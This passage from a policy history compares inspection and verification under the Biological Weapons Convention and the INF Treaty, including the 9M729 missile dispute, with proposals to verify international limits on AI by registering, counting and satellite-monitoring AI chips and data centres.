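The defenders had better evidence on company secrets. During VEREX, Canada and the Netherlands had carried out a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had done one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three reported that inspectors had gained access without compromising commercial secrets. Pearson and colleagues list eleven more practice visits that governments reported between 1996 and 2000. Nine were at vaccine plants, drug companies and other industrial sites, and two were at biodefence facilities in Spain and Australia. They concluded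 from these that the proposed visits posed minimal risk to commercial or national secrets.

The trials are good evidence that a willing host can show visitors around a drug plant without giving away its secrets. The two biodefence visits are weaker evidence, since the American programme was much larger. None of the trials tested whether visitors would notice an illegal programme, because no host was trying to hide one.

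Mahley had been more optimistic ten months before his speech. In September 2000 he told a congressional subcommittee that the United States had so far lost no sensitive military or commercial information through inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). He was confident that the country could achieve the same protection for biology.

Secret biodefence work was a real concern, though. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on American research that came close to the limits of the BWC. According to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), diplomats said the United States had left this work out of its yearly reports. If they were right, the episode explains why officials feared mandatory declarations, and it also gives other governments a reason to want them.

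### The drug companies

In February 1994, American drug companies had learned what a foreign inspection could involve when Russian visitors came to two Pfizer sites. At Vigo, Indiana, the visitors found the remains of a plant built during the Second World War to produce anthrax. Pfizer let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have revealed commercial secrets, but they alarmed the whole industry. In Liverpool the following month, the vaccine company Evans Medical handled a similar visit comfortably with help from British officials.

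*Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation* (Woollett, 1998) set out the position of PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association. Its members acknowledged that their technology could also produce weapons. They wanted any inspections to presume a company innocent and follow due process, and they feared losing confidential information. A single bacterial strain could represent much of a company's investment, according to an American bill of November 1999. The bill called for trial visits to companies during and after the negotiations (*Biological Weapons Convention*, 2016).

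Seachrist reports that industry groups would accept extensive declarations and challenge inspections, in which a government first had to present its case against a suspected site. They rejected random visits and clarification visits, which they considered useless for catching violators. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) quotes one industry statement that called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections".

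This position was reasonable for a company that expected never to be accused, because challenge inspections would have been rare, while random visits would have fallen mostly on innocent firms. But without routine visits, every inspection would have implied suspicion. The Pentagon's consultants had recommended frequent routine visits in 1983 partly to avoid this. In Kelly's view, the reaction of Pfizer and then PhRMA contributed to the American rejection of the protocol.

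### Other governments' reservations

Before Mahley spoke, about fifty states, nearly all the participants, had endorsed Tóth's text as a basis for finishing the talks. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, reports that some diplomats suspected certain states of endorsing it only because they expected the United States to reject it, which made their support risk-free.

In May, China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had still wanted to negotiate from the older draft, with its hundreds of disputes. Some developing countries wanted to end the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments coordinate their export controls on biological and chemical materials. They saw these controls as discriminating against their industries. After Mahley's speech, Australia's delegate said that the outcome depended on "much more than this latest development in the US position",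 since some countries had never treated the protocol as urgent and others had favoured weaker provisions. Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared some of the American concerns. Most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" and spoke instead of confidence in compliance.

Nobody can know whether the remaining states would have reached agreement if the United States had stayed, but they did not try to finish the protocol without it. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and diplomats expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did. Inspections would then have covered only the protocol's supporters. The session ended on 18 August without an agreed report because delegates could not decide whether to blame the United States in it.

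In December, less than two hours before the end of a conference of all BWC members, the United States proposed terminating the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year. The mandate formally survived, and members later set up today's Working Group without prejudice to it, according to the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

### What chemical weapons inspectors had to work with

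The CWC, which bans chemical weapons, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Unlike the BWC, it has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its members can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, although none has ever done so.

Mahley argued that its system could not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are often toxic and corrosive, and it is economical to make them in only a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. By contrast, almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work. Pearson and colleagues replied that the CWC was selective too. Plants making small amounts of a listed chemical did not have to declare it, and inspectors concentrated on the most dangerous chemicals. Their figures for the year 2000 show how unevenly the inspectorate planned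 its visits:

| Type of chemical site | Sites open to inspection | Planned inspections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close relatives | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | 178 | 67 | 38% |
| Schedule 3: ingredients made in bulk | 429 | 34 | 8% |
| Other organic chemical plants | 5,500 | 6 | 0.1% |

The protocol's 3.6% fits within this range. But the comparison supports Mahley, because CWC inspectors could focus most of their effort on a few hundred sites handling known chemicals. Biological inspectors would have had more trouble deciding which facilities mattered most. Chemical inspectors could also watch the destruction of declared weapons and factories, much as INF inspectors had done with missiles, but no BWC member had admitted to a stockpile.

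The politics also differed. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, thought that chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their industry's role in chemical warfare. Drug companies had no such history. No country has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a reason for caution about how much the BWC lost without one. Governments that had never lodged a complaint over Sverdlovsk might also have hesitated to demand an investigation under the protocol.

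Biology made a strong inspection system difficult, but it does not explain why the United States preferred no system to a weak one. American officials knew in 1994 that biological equipment was dual-use, yet they proposed a binding system with short-notice inspections that could include private companies. By 2001 the industry had organised against routine visits, a new administration had taken office, and years of bargaining had weakened the draft, partly at American request.

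In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley claimed that deterring cheating required more access than any state could safely allow. The trial visits suggest that drug plants could safely allow more than he thought. The visits to Russia are the only evidence here of what inspectors can find when a host is hiding something. The inspectors found a good deal, but defectors had told them where to look, and they could not enter the military laboratories. Kelly doubted that any inspection procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

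## 2001–2026: Both treaties without inspections

INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, and eight weeks later the United States rejected the BWC protocol. Both treaties then depended on government declarations, intelligence and diplomacy. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 over a missile that American intelligence had found and Russia refused to give up. The BWC is still in force, but its members have no agreed way to establish whether an accusation is true.

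### Two tests that looked legal

The missile was the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account of the American case in November 2018, and the Congressional Research Service summarised it in an updated report the following year. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s and had completed a full flight-test programme by 2015.

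Russia used the exception that let a government test missiles for ships and aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. It first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. It then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher, but kept those flights under 500 kilometres.

| What an observer could see | Legal explanation |
|---|---|
| A long flight from a fixed launcher | A cruise missile for ships or aircraft |
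| A short flight from a mobile launcher | A ground-launched missile below the treaty's lower limit |
| The same missile making both flights | None |

The long flights showed that the 9M729 had a banned range, and the short ones showed that soldiers could fire it from a vehicle. The combination breached the treaty even without a single test that demonstrated both, because the treaty's limit applied to how far a cruise missile could fly on all its fuel.

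The American argument holds only if both sets of flights used the same missile. The United States did not claim that a similar, slightly shorter Russian cruise missile, the 9M728, broke the treaty. If the mobile launcher had fired only 9M728s, the tests would have been legal. The State Department said the two missiles were distinct, but American officials never published the tracking data that would have let outsiders check.

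According to press reports, the United States first suspected a violation in 2008. Officials began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and published their finding in July 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. The United States therefore had about eight years of warning before the deployment, which is ample by the standards of arms control.

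### Five years of accusations

The finding of July 2014 named no missile and cited no evidence. Over the next few years, American officials privately gave Russia more information, including the test coordinates, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launch vehicle. Russia denied that any such missile existed until the United States published the name 9M729 in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but still denied that its range was illegal.

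Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the 9M729 was an improved missile for the short-range Iskander system and that, in a test at its longest range on 18 September 2017, it had flown less than 480 kilometres. This did not answer the American charge, because the important tests were over by 2015, according to Coats, and because a short flight does not show how far a missile could have gone with the fuel it can carry.

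Russia made three accusations of its own. It argued that the target missiles used in American missile defence tests were banned, that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that the treaty allowed such targets, that drones return to base and so are not missiles, and that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment needed to fire cruise missiles.

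Russia's charge about the Mk-41 launchers in Romania was the hardest to dismiss, because American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from Mk-41s. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land. The test made Russia's concern more plausible, though it did not prove that the launchers in Romania could have done the same.

The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 at the request of the United States. Both sides raised complaints but made no progress. The commission met again in December 2017, when the participants agreed that the treaty was important and Russia repeated its denial. According to the State Department, the two governments discussed the issue about thirty times before November 2018.

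The United States also tried pressure. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced sanctions on companies involved in the missile and began research on a conventional ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody built or flew one. It promised to end both measures if Russia returned to compliance. Congress authorised $58 million for defences and other responses to the Russian missile. This pressure was evidently too weak to change Russian policy.

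The breach was also less dangerous militarily than the language about it implied. James Mattis, the defence secretary, told senators in 2017 that the missile would give Russia no "significant military advantage", though he feared that tolerating it would undermine other arms control agreements. Verification had succeeded by Nitze's 1987 standard, because the United States found the missile well before it could alter the military balance, but that standard assumed that a useful response would be available after the warning.

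### The treaty's last months

On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited the Russian missile and China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles with the banned ranges. Russian compliance would have removed only the first reason.

By then the United States had persuaded its allies. In July 2018 NATO's leaders called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment", and in December their foreign ministers stated outright that the 9M729 broke the treaty, more than four years after the first public finding of a violation. The same day, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply.

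American and Russian diplomats met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach a banned range, if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. A demonstration flight would have been little better, because Russia could have loaded less fuel.

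Eight days later Russia showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister. Russian officials said the 9M729 was longer than the 9M728 because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system. No NATO government sent anyone. On 2 February both countries suspended their participation, and the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

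### Would inspectors have caught the missile?

RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, a commentary from a London defence institute, attributes much of the treaty's failure to the end of inspections. It argues that if the treaty had still allowed inspections on demand, the two governments might have settled the matter privately within a year, before Russia deployed the missile. It concedes that a government determined to keep the missile would have hidden the evidence or turned inspectors away, claiming they wanted to see too much, but if it had turned them away, the United States could at least have pointed to a public refusal.

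The commentary refers to a new right to challenge inspections. Extending the 1988 inspections would have achieved less, because those teams could visit only sites that the Soviet Union had declared. The permanent monitors were at Votkinsk, which made ballistic missiles, but another company made the 9M729. Inspectors would have had a better chance of finding the missile at the Kapustin Yar test range, where Soviet crews had destroyed SS-20s under the treaty and where one of the first units with the new missile remained in 2016. But Russian officials would have had most of a day's warning that a team was on its way to some site, and could have hidden the missiles.

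Inspectors who found a 9M729 would have needed a way to tell it from the legal 9M728. At Votkinsk, they had known which measurement separated an SS-20 from an SS-25, but no such measurement existed for the two cruise missiles. The Russian explanation and a larger fuel tank could both explain the 9M729's extra length. The best evidence of its range came from its flights, which American intelligence had observed without inspectors.

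Inspections would probably have been most useful in countering Russia's denials. For more than three years Russia could say that the missile did not exist, while the United States withheld details to protect its sources. A 2014 inspection report, signed by both sides and recording an unfamiliar canister, would have been hard to deny and would not have exposed any intelligence sources. Inspectors might also have deterred the project. The missile's development seems to have begun soon after they left, although that does not prove that their departure caused it.

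Nelson (2019) argues in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control* that governments increasingly value arms control for the information it provides, and are less likely to abandon a treaty that gives them a lot of information about a rival. On this view, the INF Treaty lost much of its value in 2001, when its inspections ended. The later history of New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is only partly encouraging. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, even though the treaty had regular inspections and detailed data exchanges.

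Nelson also proposes that future treaties define degrees of violation and attach responses that begin almost automatically once a consultative body finds that a party has crossed a threshold. This would address the weakest point in the American case, where five years of findings had led to few consequences. But it requires a body that can reach a finding over the objection of the accused. The Special Verification Commission needed Russia's agreement, so a response that depended on its finding would never have started.

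### After the treaty

In 2019 Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles in the ranges the INF Treaty had banned unless the United States did so first. NATO gave the offer little weight because, by the American count, Russia had already deployed several battalions of 9M729s. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its 2019 promise, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

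That autumn, Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they identified the missile correctly, it can fly farther than the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit, as the United States claimed and Russia denied from 2014 to 2019.

### What BWC members report

The BWC has never had inspections. Its only regular source of information is its confidence-building measures, the yearly reports governments file on matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. More governments now file them than ever before. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), part of British observer Richard Guthrie's series from meetings in Geneva, counts 106 reports for 2023 and 113 for 2024. The total for 2025 had reached 117 by 9 December,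 the sixth record in a row.

Of the 189 members, 117 (62%) submitted reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites an official count of 113 reports, of which 74 were restricted to member governments. Independent researchers could therefore see reports from only 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership.

The reports have some value because a government filling in the forms has to find out what its own ministries, universities and companies are doing, and may discover gaps in its laws. Japan encourages newcomers to begin with whichever forms they can manage. The members have never settled how much information to require, since simpler forms would bring in more reports but make each one less informative.

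An Implementation Support Unit collects the reports. It started in 2006 with three staff, and members added a fourth post in 2022. By comparison, the chemical weapons inspectorate employs about 500 people. The unit may remind governments to file, but it has no authority to check what they write, so a false report would go unnoticed unless another government knew it was false.

### Two complaints

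Members have twice used the Biological Weapons Convention's formal procedures against another country. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from a State Department aircraft that crossed the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke so that a nearby Cuban airliner could see the plane. Cuba requested consultations under Article V, and members met in Geneva that August.

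They studied papers from both governments but had no inspectors to send and no independent samples. In December the chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. As with the anthrax in Sverdlovsk, there was a possible innocent explanation, since insects can also reach an island on the wind or in cargo, but this time no scientists went to test it.

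Russia made the second complaint in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine answered that the American money paid for disease surveillance and safer storage of dangerous germs. Consultations in August and September ended without agreement.

In October Russia turned to the Security Council, the first time any member had invoked Article VI. It proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if the three countries opposing it had no veto power.

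UN officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that they had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. The vote therefore showed that Russia had persuaded almost nobody, but it did not establish what the laboratories were doing. When a treaty provides no way to check accusations, an innocent country cannot use it to disprove a false one. Russia has kept pressing the issue, for instance by proposing that members report any military laboratories they run abroad.

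### The Working Group

In December 2022 the BWC's members agreed to discuss verification for the first time since the protocol failed. They set up a Working Group to cover seven subjects: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It had 60 working days over four years to produce recommendations for the next review conference, in 2027.

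The group decides by consensus, so any member can veto a decision. Late in 2024, many governments wanted a special conference to adopt the parts that were nearly ready, but Russia blocked it with an objection about the group's mandate. Since 2023, Russia has also kept the annual meetings of members from discussing anything of substance by disputing the rights of observers. Guthrie distinguishes Russia from Iran, the other country that has often blocked agreement, because he considers Iran's objections substantive.

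Even the most ambitious version of the group's report would not create inspections. It would establish a body to review scientific developments, another to support cooperation, and an open-ended group to consider compliance and verification for about 20 days a year. According to Guthrie, some delegates pointed out in December 2025 that a new BWC organisation would be at least a decade away even if members started negotiating immediately.

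BWC members do not yet agree on what verification should cover. In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy old stocks. Other countries wanted it to consider the whole treaty, including Article X, in which members promise access to biological technology for peaceful purposes. Some of these countries regard Western export controls as a breach of that promise. Members also disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

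The session of 17 to 21 August began badly, with delegates objecting in public to wording they had accepted in private. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sent them home early on the first day to consider whether they wanted to be serious. They then made progress in small groups. By the end, delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft, at least informally, up from about 75% in February, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They settled almost all of the list of verification topics for the future group.

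The percentage makes agreement look closer than it was, because it measures the amount of text and the remaining passages included old disputes over sanctions, export controls and the role of consensus. Members had also accepted each paragraph only on condition that they agreed on the whole. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American security organisation, also singled out transfers of biological materials and technology as deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure could make the whole process collapse.

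The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was scheduled for five days. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He pointed out that the treaty still had no means of verifying compliance. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports the same speech. The group's recommendations will need the approval of the 2027 review conference, which also decides by consensus, and the next one is not due until 2032.

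### President Trump's proposal to verify the BWC with AI

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead enforcement of the BWC, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* reports finding no official text of his prepared remarks, and raises the possibility that other parts of the government had not approved some of the speech's policy comments.

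The announcement still attracted attention, because the United States had resisted verification of the BWC since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). In December 2025 the United States held an event about it in Geneva, attended by Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, but left many aspects of the plan open.

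Analysts see the best prospects in work that needs no access to a laboratory. The Georgetown article describes a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Software translates the members' yearly reports, puts them into a common format and looks for omissions or contradictions.
2. It compares them with public information such as scientific papers, patents, government budgets and equipment purchases.
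3. It flags unusual changes, for example a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing or buys much more equipment for handling dangerous germs.
4. Human analysts examine the flag and discard it if they find an ordinary explanation.
5. If doubts remain, a government asks the country concerned for an explanation, and can request consultations under Article V.

The article suggests a voluntary one-year trial to measure whether reports become more complete and whether the flags lead to useful exchanges between governments. AI could also help investigators after an outbreak, for example by modelling how a disease had spread or looking for signs that someone had altered the germ.

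Such a system would make better use of existing information, but that information is uneven. Most of the yearly reports are restricted, and 72 members had filed none for 2025 by early December. The software would mostly flag open countries that publish many papers, and would have little to examine from a secretive government. Mahley's 2001 objection that inspectors would spend most of their time in the countries least likely to cheat applies here too. A cheating government could also publish misleading data.

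False alarms would also be a problem, because illegal programmes are presumably rare. Suppose the system watched 2,500 facilities, the number the protocol's defenders had assumed, and five of them were making weapons. If it flagged 80% of the weapons sites and only 2% of the innocent ones, it would produce four correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right. These numbers, apart from the 2,500, are invented, but any system that searches for something very rare will have this problem unless its false-alarm rate is extremely low.

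Inspectors could clear up 54 warnings by visiting the sites, but the BWC has no inspections, so governments could only ask questions and judge the answers. They might distrust the warnings because, as Guthrie points out, they may be unable to see how an AI system reached its result. Guthrie adds that a shared system trained on secret intelligence might leak that intelligence. The members would also have to decide who runs the system, and many would not accept one from an American company.

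The Sverdlovsk outbreak shows what kind of evidence would be missing. Software could have quickly matched the victims' movements to the wind records in 1979, but the KGB and the victims' families had the names and movements, and no foreigner could interview the families.

Fluegel accepts that AI will not solve the verification problem and values the speech mainly as a political opening. He recommends that diplomats propose projects the administration would like, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer countries for disease research and for writing their yearly reports. In December 2025 he warned that the opening was already closing for lack of action. The Working Group's meetings since then have shown little sign that the American position on inspections has changed. In August 2026 the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passages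 on verification.

### Two American accusations against Russia

Since 2021 the State Department has also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the BWC. The case is unusually close to that of the 9M729 missile, because the US government made both accusations against Russia in the same series of annual reports.

In the missile case, the United States could identify a particular object. It gave Russia the missile's name, the companies that made it and the places where it had flown. Russia eventually admitted that the missile existed, which narrowed the dispute to whether its range exceeded the treaty's limit in kilometres. NATO's members, some of which had their own intelligence services, came to agree with the American finding. Russia still kept the missile, and the strongest step available to the United States under the treaty was to withdraw.

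The accusation about biological weapons has not advanced nearly as far. The public reports are mainly about Russia's failure to account for the Soviet programme, and contain little evidence of current weapons that another government could check. Russia denies having any such weapons. The military laboratories that British and American visitors were unable to enter in the 1990s are still closed to them, and even a full list of the germs inside would not show whether the work was for defence. The United States has not taken its accusation to the Security Council, where Russia could veto an investigation.

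## 2023–2026: Proposals for declaring, counting and locating AI chips

The American case that Russia violated the INF Treaty got further than the case that it violated the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it concerned a missile that both governments could name. Proposals to verify limits on AI usually focus on a similarly identifiable object, the chip. Chips are physical goods, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Algorithms and training data also drive progress in AI, but they are harder to track, as Baker pointed out in 2023.

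Few companies make AI chips. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that these chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Such shortages could help inspectors, because a company would have to explain where its memory went if it reported fewer chips than its memory purchases allowed.

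But AI chips are legal to own, whereas a single SS-20 found after 1991 would have proved a breach of the INF Treaty. Under the example agreement between the United States and China, both countries would own millions of covered chips, and a country would breach the agreement by using them for an undeclared run. Inspectors could count chips to estimate how large a secret run could be, but they would need other methods to find out what the chips compute.

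### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

Baker found no earlier research that closely examined what nuclear verification could teach about AI. Baker's study covers nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and test bans. For each objection that governments or companies might raise to AI inspections, Baker asked whether a nuclear verification system had overcome one at least as serious.

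The most obvious objection to these proposals was secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their missile bases were, so countries should be able to disclose the locations of data centres. Inspectors can also check what they need to without learning secrets. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

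Baker roughly estimates that data centre inspections would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear inspections. This estimate assumes that the rules apply only to large-scale training in data centres, and that ordinary consumer chips cannot be used to evade them.

Another obstacle was the lack of precedents and legal powers. Baker observed that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for instance, started with research reactors. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared ones. The agency could respond at once with existing but unused powers, such as environmental sampling, while powers that each country had to ratify took years longer.

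Baker was cautiously optimistic, provided that engineers developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend quickly.

Later work supports Baker's view that inspectors could check known data centres, but it makes a complete count of chips look harder. Baker expected inspectors to account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, but smugglers have since moved large numbers of chips out of official channels. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Newer proposals also rely more on remote monitoring, with inspectors following up on what it finds.

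### A registry of chips

The AI counterpart of the INF data exchange would be a registry of covered chips. It could work like this:

1. Chipmakers report the serial number of every covered chip that leaves the factory.
2. Distributors, server manufacturers and data centre operators report each transfer.
3. Each government declares the sites where its chips are and how many each site holds.
4. The joint secretariat compares these reports and calculates what is missing.

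For each country, the calculation in the last step resembles ordinary stock-taking:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips − chips at declared sites

Production is the easiest number to check, because there are few factories and outsiders can compare their reported output with memory purchases and sales. Inspectors could also watch the factory exits, as Americans did at Votkinsk. But they would have to open packages and count the chips, which are far too small for the measuring methods that worked on missiles.

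The initial count of chips is the weak point, because companies have already sold millions that nobody had to register. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but these give only a minimum for the number of diverted chips, and researchers have to estimate the rest from them. American inspectors at Votkinsk had the same difficulty with missiles that had left the plant before the inspectors arrived.

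The registry would also need a common unit, because chips differ greatly in speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100 equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by an H100's. This lets analysts add Huawei's chips to Nvidia's, but two clusters with the same total may perform differently in a long training run if one has slower memory or network connections.

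### What a missing 1% could do

If the registry covered 5 million chips, all as fast as an H100, and inspectors could not account for 1% of them, those 50,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. This assumes that they run at 40% of peak speed, which gives a total of 2 × 10^19 operations per second. One percent of the Soviet missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty was 18 missiles. The chip figures are illustrative, but they show that a chip registry would have to be much more accurate than the INF missile count.

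| Share of 5 million chips missing | Chips | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 579 days |
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 116 days |
| 1% | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 2% | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 5% | 250,000 | 12 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. If monitors need 60 days to notice and confirm a secret run, they can catch it before it ends only if fewer than about 48,000 chips are missing, which is just under 1% of 5 million. With the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, that limit falls to 0.24% of the total. As the number of chips grows, the registry would have to become more accurate every year to provide the same warning.

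A gap of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. The 450,000 smuggled chips would be about 2% of that worldwide count, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same types of chip. China could declare the smuggled chips when it joined the agreement, but it would have to explain how it acquired them.

Eighteen hidden SS-20s would have carried 54 warheads, a small addition to the thousands the Soviet Union held legally. Nitze could also argue that a missile force loses value if its crews cannot practise. A secret AI cluster, however, needs no visible tests, and 50,000 chips would be enough to complete a training run that the agreement forbids.

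Some chips missing from the registry would be broken, thrown away or entered under the wrong serial number, so a gap would not prove cheating. A cheat would have to falsify the records and then bring the chips together or link several sites. At one megawatt per thousand H100s, 50,000 of them need about 50 megawatts, a large industrial load that the cheat would also have to conceal. An observer could find either the false records or the power use.

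Nuclear inspectors have seldom had to rule out secret sites within weeks. According to Baker, the IAEA was still evaluating in 2021 whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection agreements had undeclared nuclear activity. Such delays matter less when a secret programme needs years to produce a weapon.

### Counting chips in data centres

Baseline inspections of data centres could work like those of missile bases, with teams checking the declared numbers against what they find in the racks. A hall might hold 100,000 chips, too many to examine one by one, so inspectors would count the servers and read the serial numbers of a random sample.

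The formula for opening canisters at Votkinsk also applies to checking chips. If 1% of the declared chips are missing or fake, a check of 300 random chips has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. The sample hardly needs to grow with the number of declared chips. Inspectors could check the chips without access to the software or data on them, much as the soft covers protected the design of American and Russian warheads.

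Later inspections at short notice would show whether the chips were still there. Without them, an operator could pass the first inspection, then send working chips to a secret site and leave broken ones in the racks. At eight chips per server, removing or returning 50,000 chips means handling 6,250 servers, which is hard to do in the hour that the INF Treaty gave a host after inspectors named a site. A few dozen chips would fit in a van, but they would be of little use for a training run of 10^26 operations.

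Like INF inspectors, these teams would see only declared sites. They could confirm that the 4.95 million chips in the example were at their registered locations without learning anything about the other 50,000. Finding those would depend mainly on monitoring from outside.

### What outsiders can see at Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI, a private research group, has followed its construction from satellite images. The group's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates the site's computing capacity as each building started up.

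| Image | What it showed | H100 equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with cooling fans turning | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, a crane over Building 4 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4, cars parked in front | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |

The analysts could tell that a building was running because moving fan blades leave coloured traces in satellite pictures. They also found that the west and south zones of the campus have enough cooling for AI work, but the north zone does not. They estimated the computers' electricity use from the cooling equipment.

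Estimating the number of chips required more assumptions. The images do not show what is in the racks, so the analysts inferred from company statements and chip supplies that Huawei was using its Ascend 910B and 910C. They also assumed that about 76% of the rack space was occupied, a figure reported for the wider Horinger area. If every rack were full, the capacity would be about a third higher. The chip type matters even more, because at one megawatt per thousand H100s, 170 megawatts could power about 170,000 H100s, twice the estimated capacity.

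Such estimates are good enough to test a government's declaration. If China declared 20,000 H100 equivalents at Horinger, other governments would have a strong reason to question that figure because of the cooling towers, but they could not reasonably accuse China of cheating if it declared 70,000.

Horinger was also an easy case. Huawei began building after an official ceremony, and a local government announced the completion of another building in September 2026. A secret site would not be announced, and its builders might cool it with river water or put it inside an existing factory. Governments have better satellites than Epoch AI and can intercept communications, but they would first have to know where to look.

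A run could also start and finish between pictures. Building 4 looked unfinished in one picture and active in another taken 68 days later, and the 50,000 chips in the example could complete their run in less time than that. More frequent images would show when a building started up, but turning fans look the same whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

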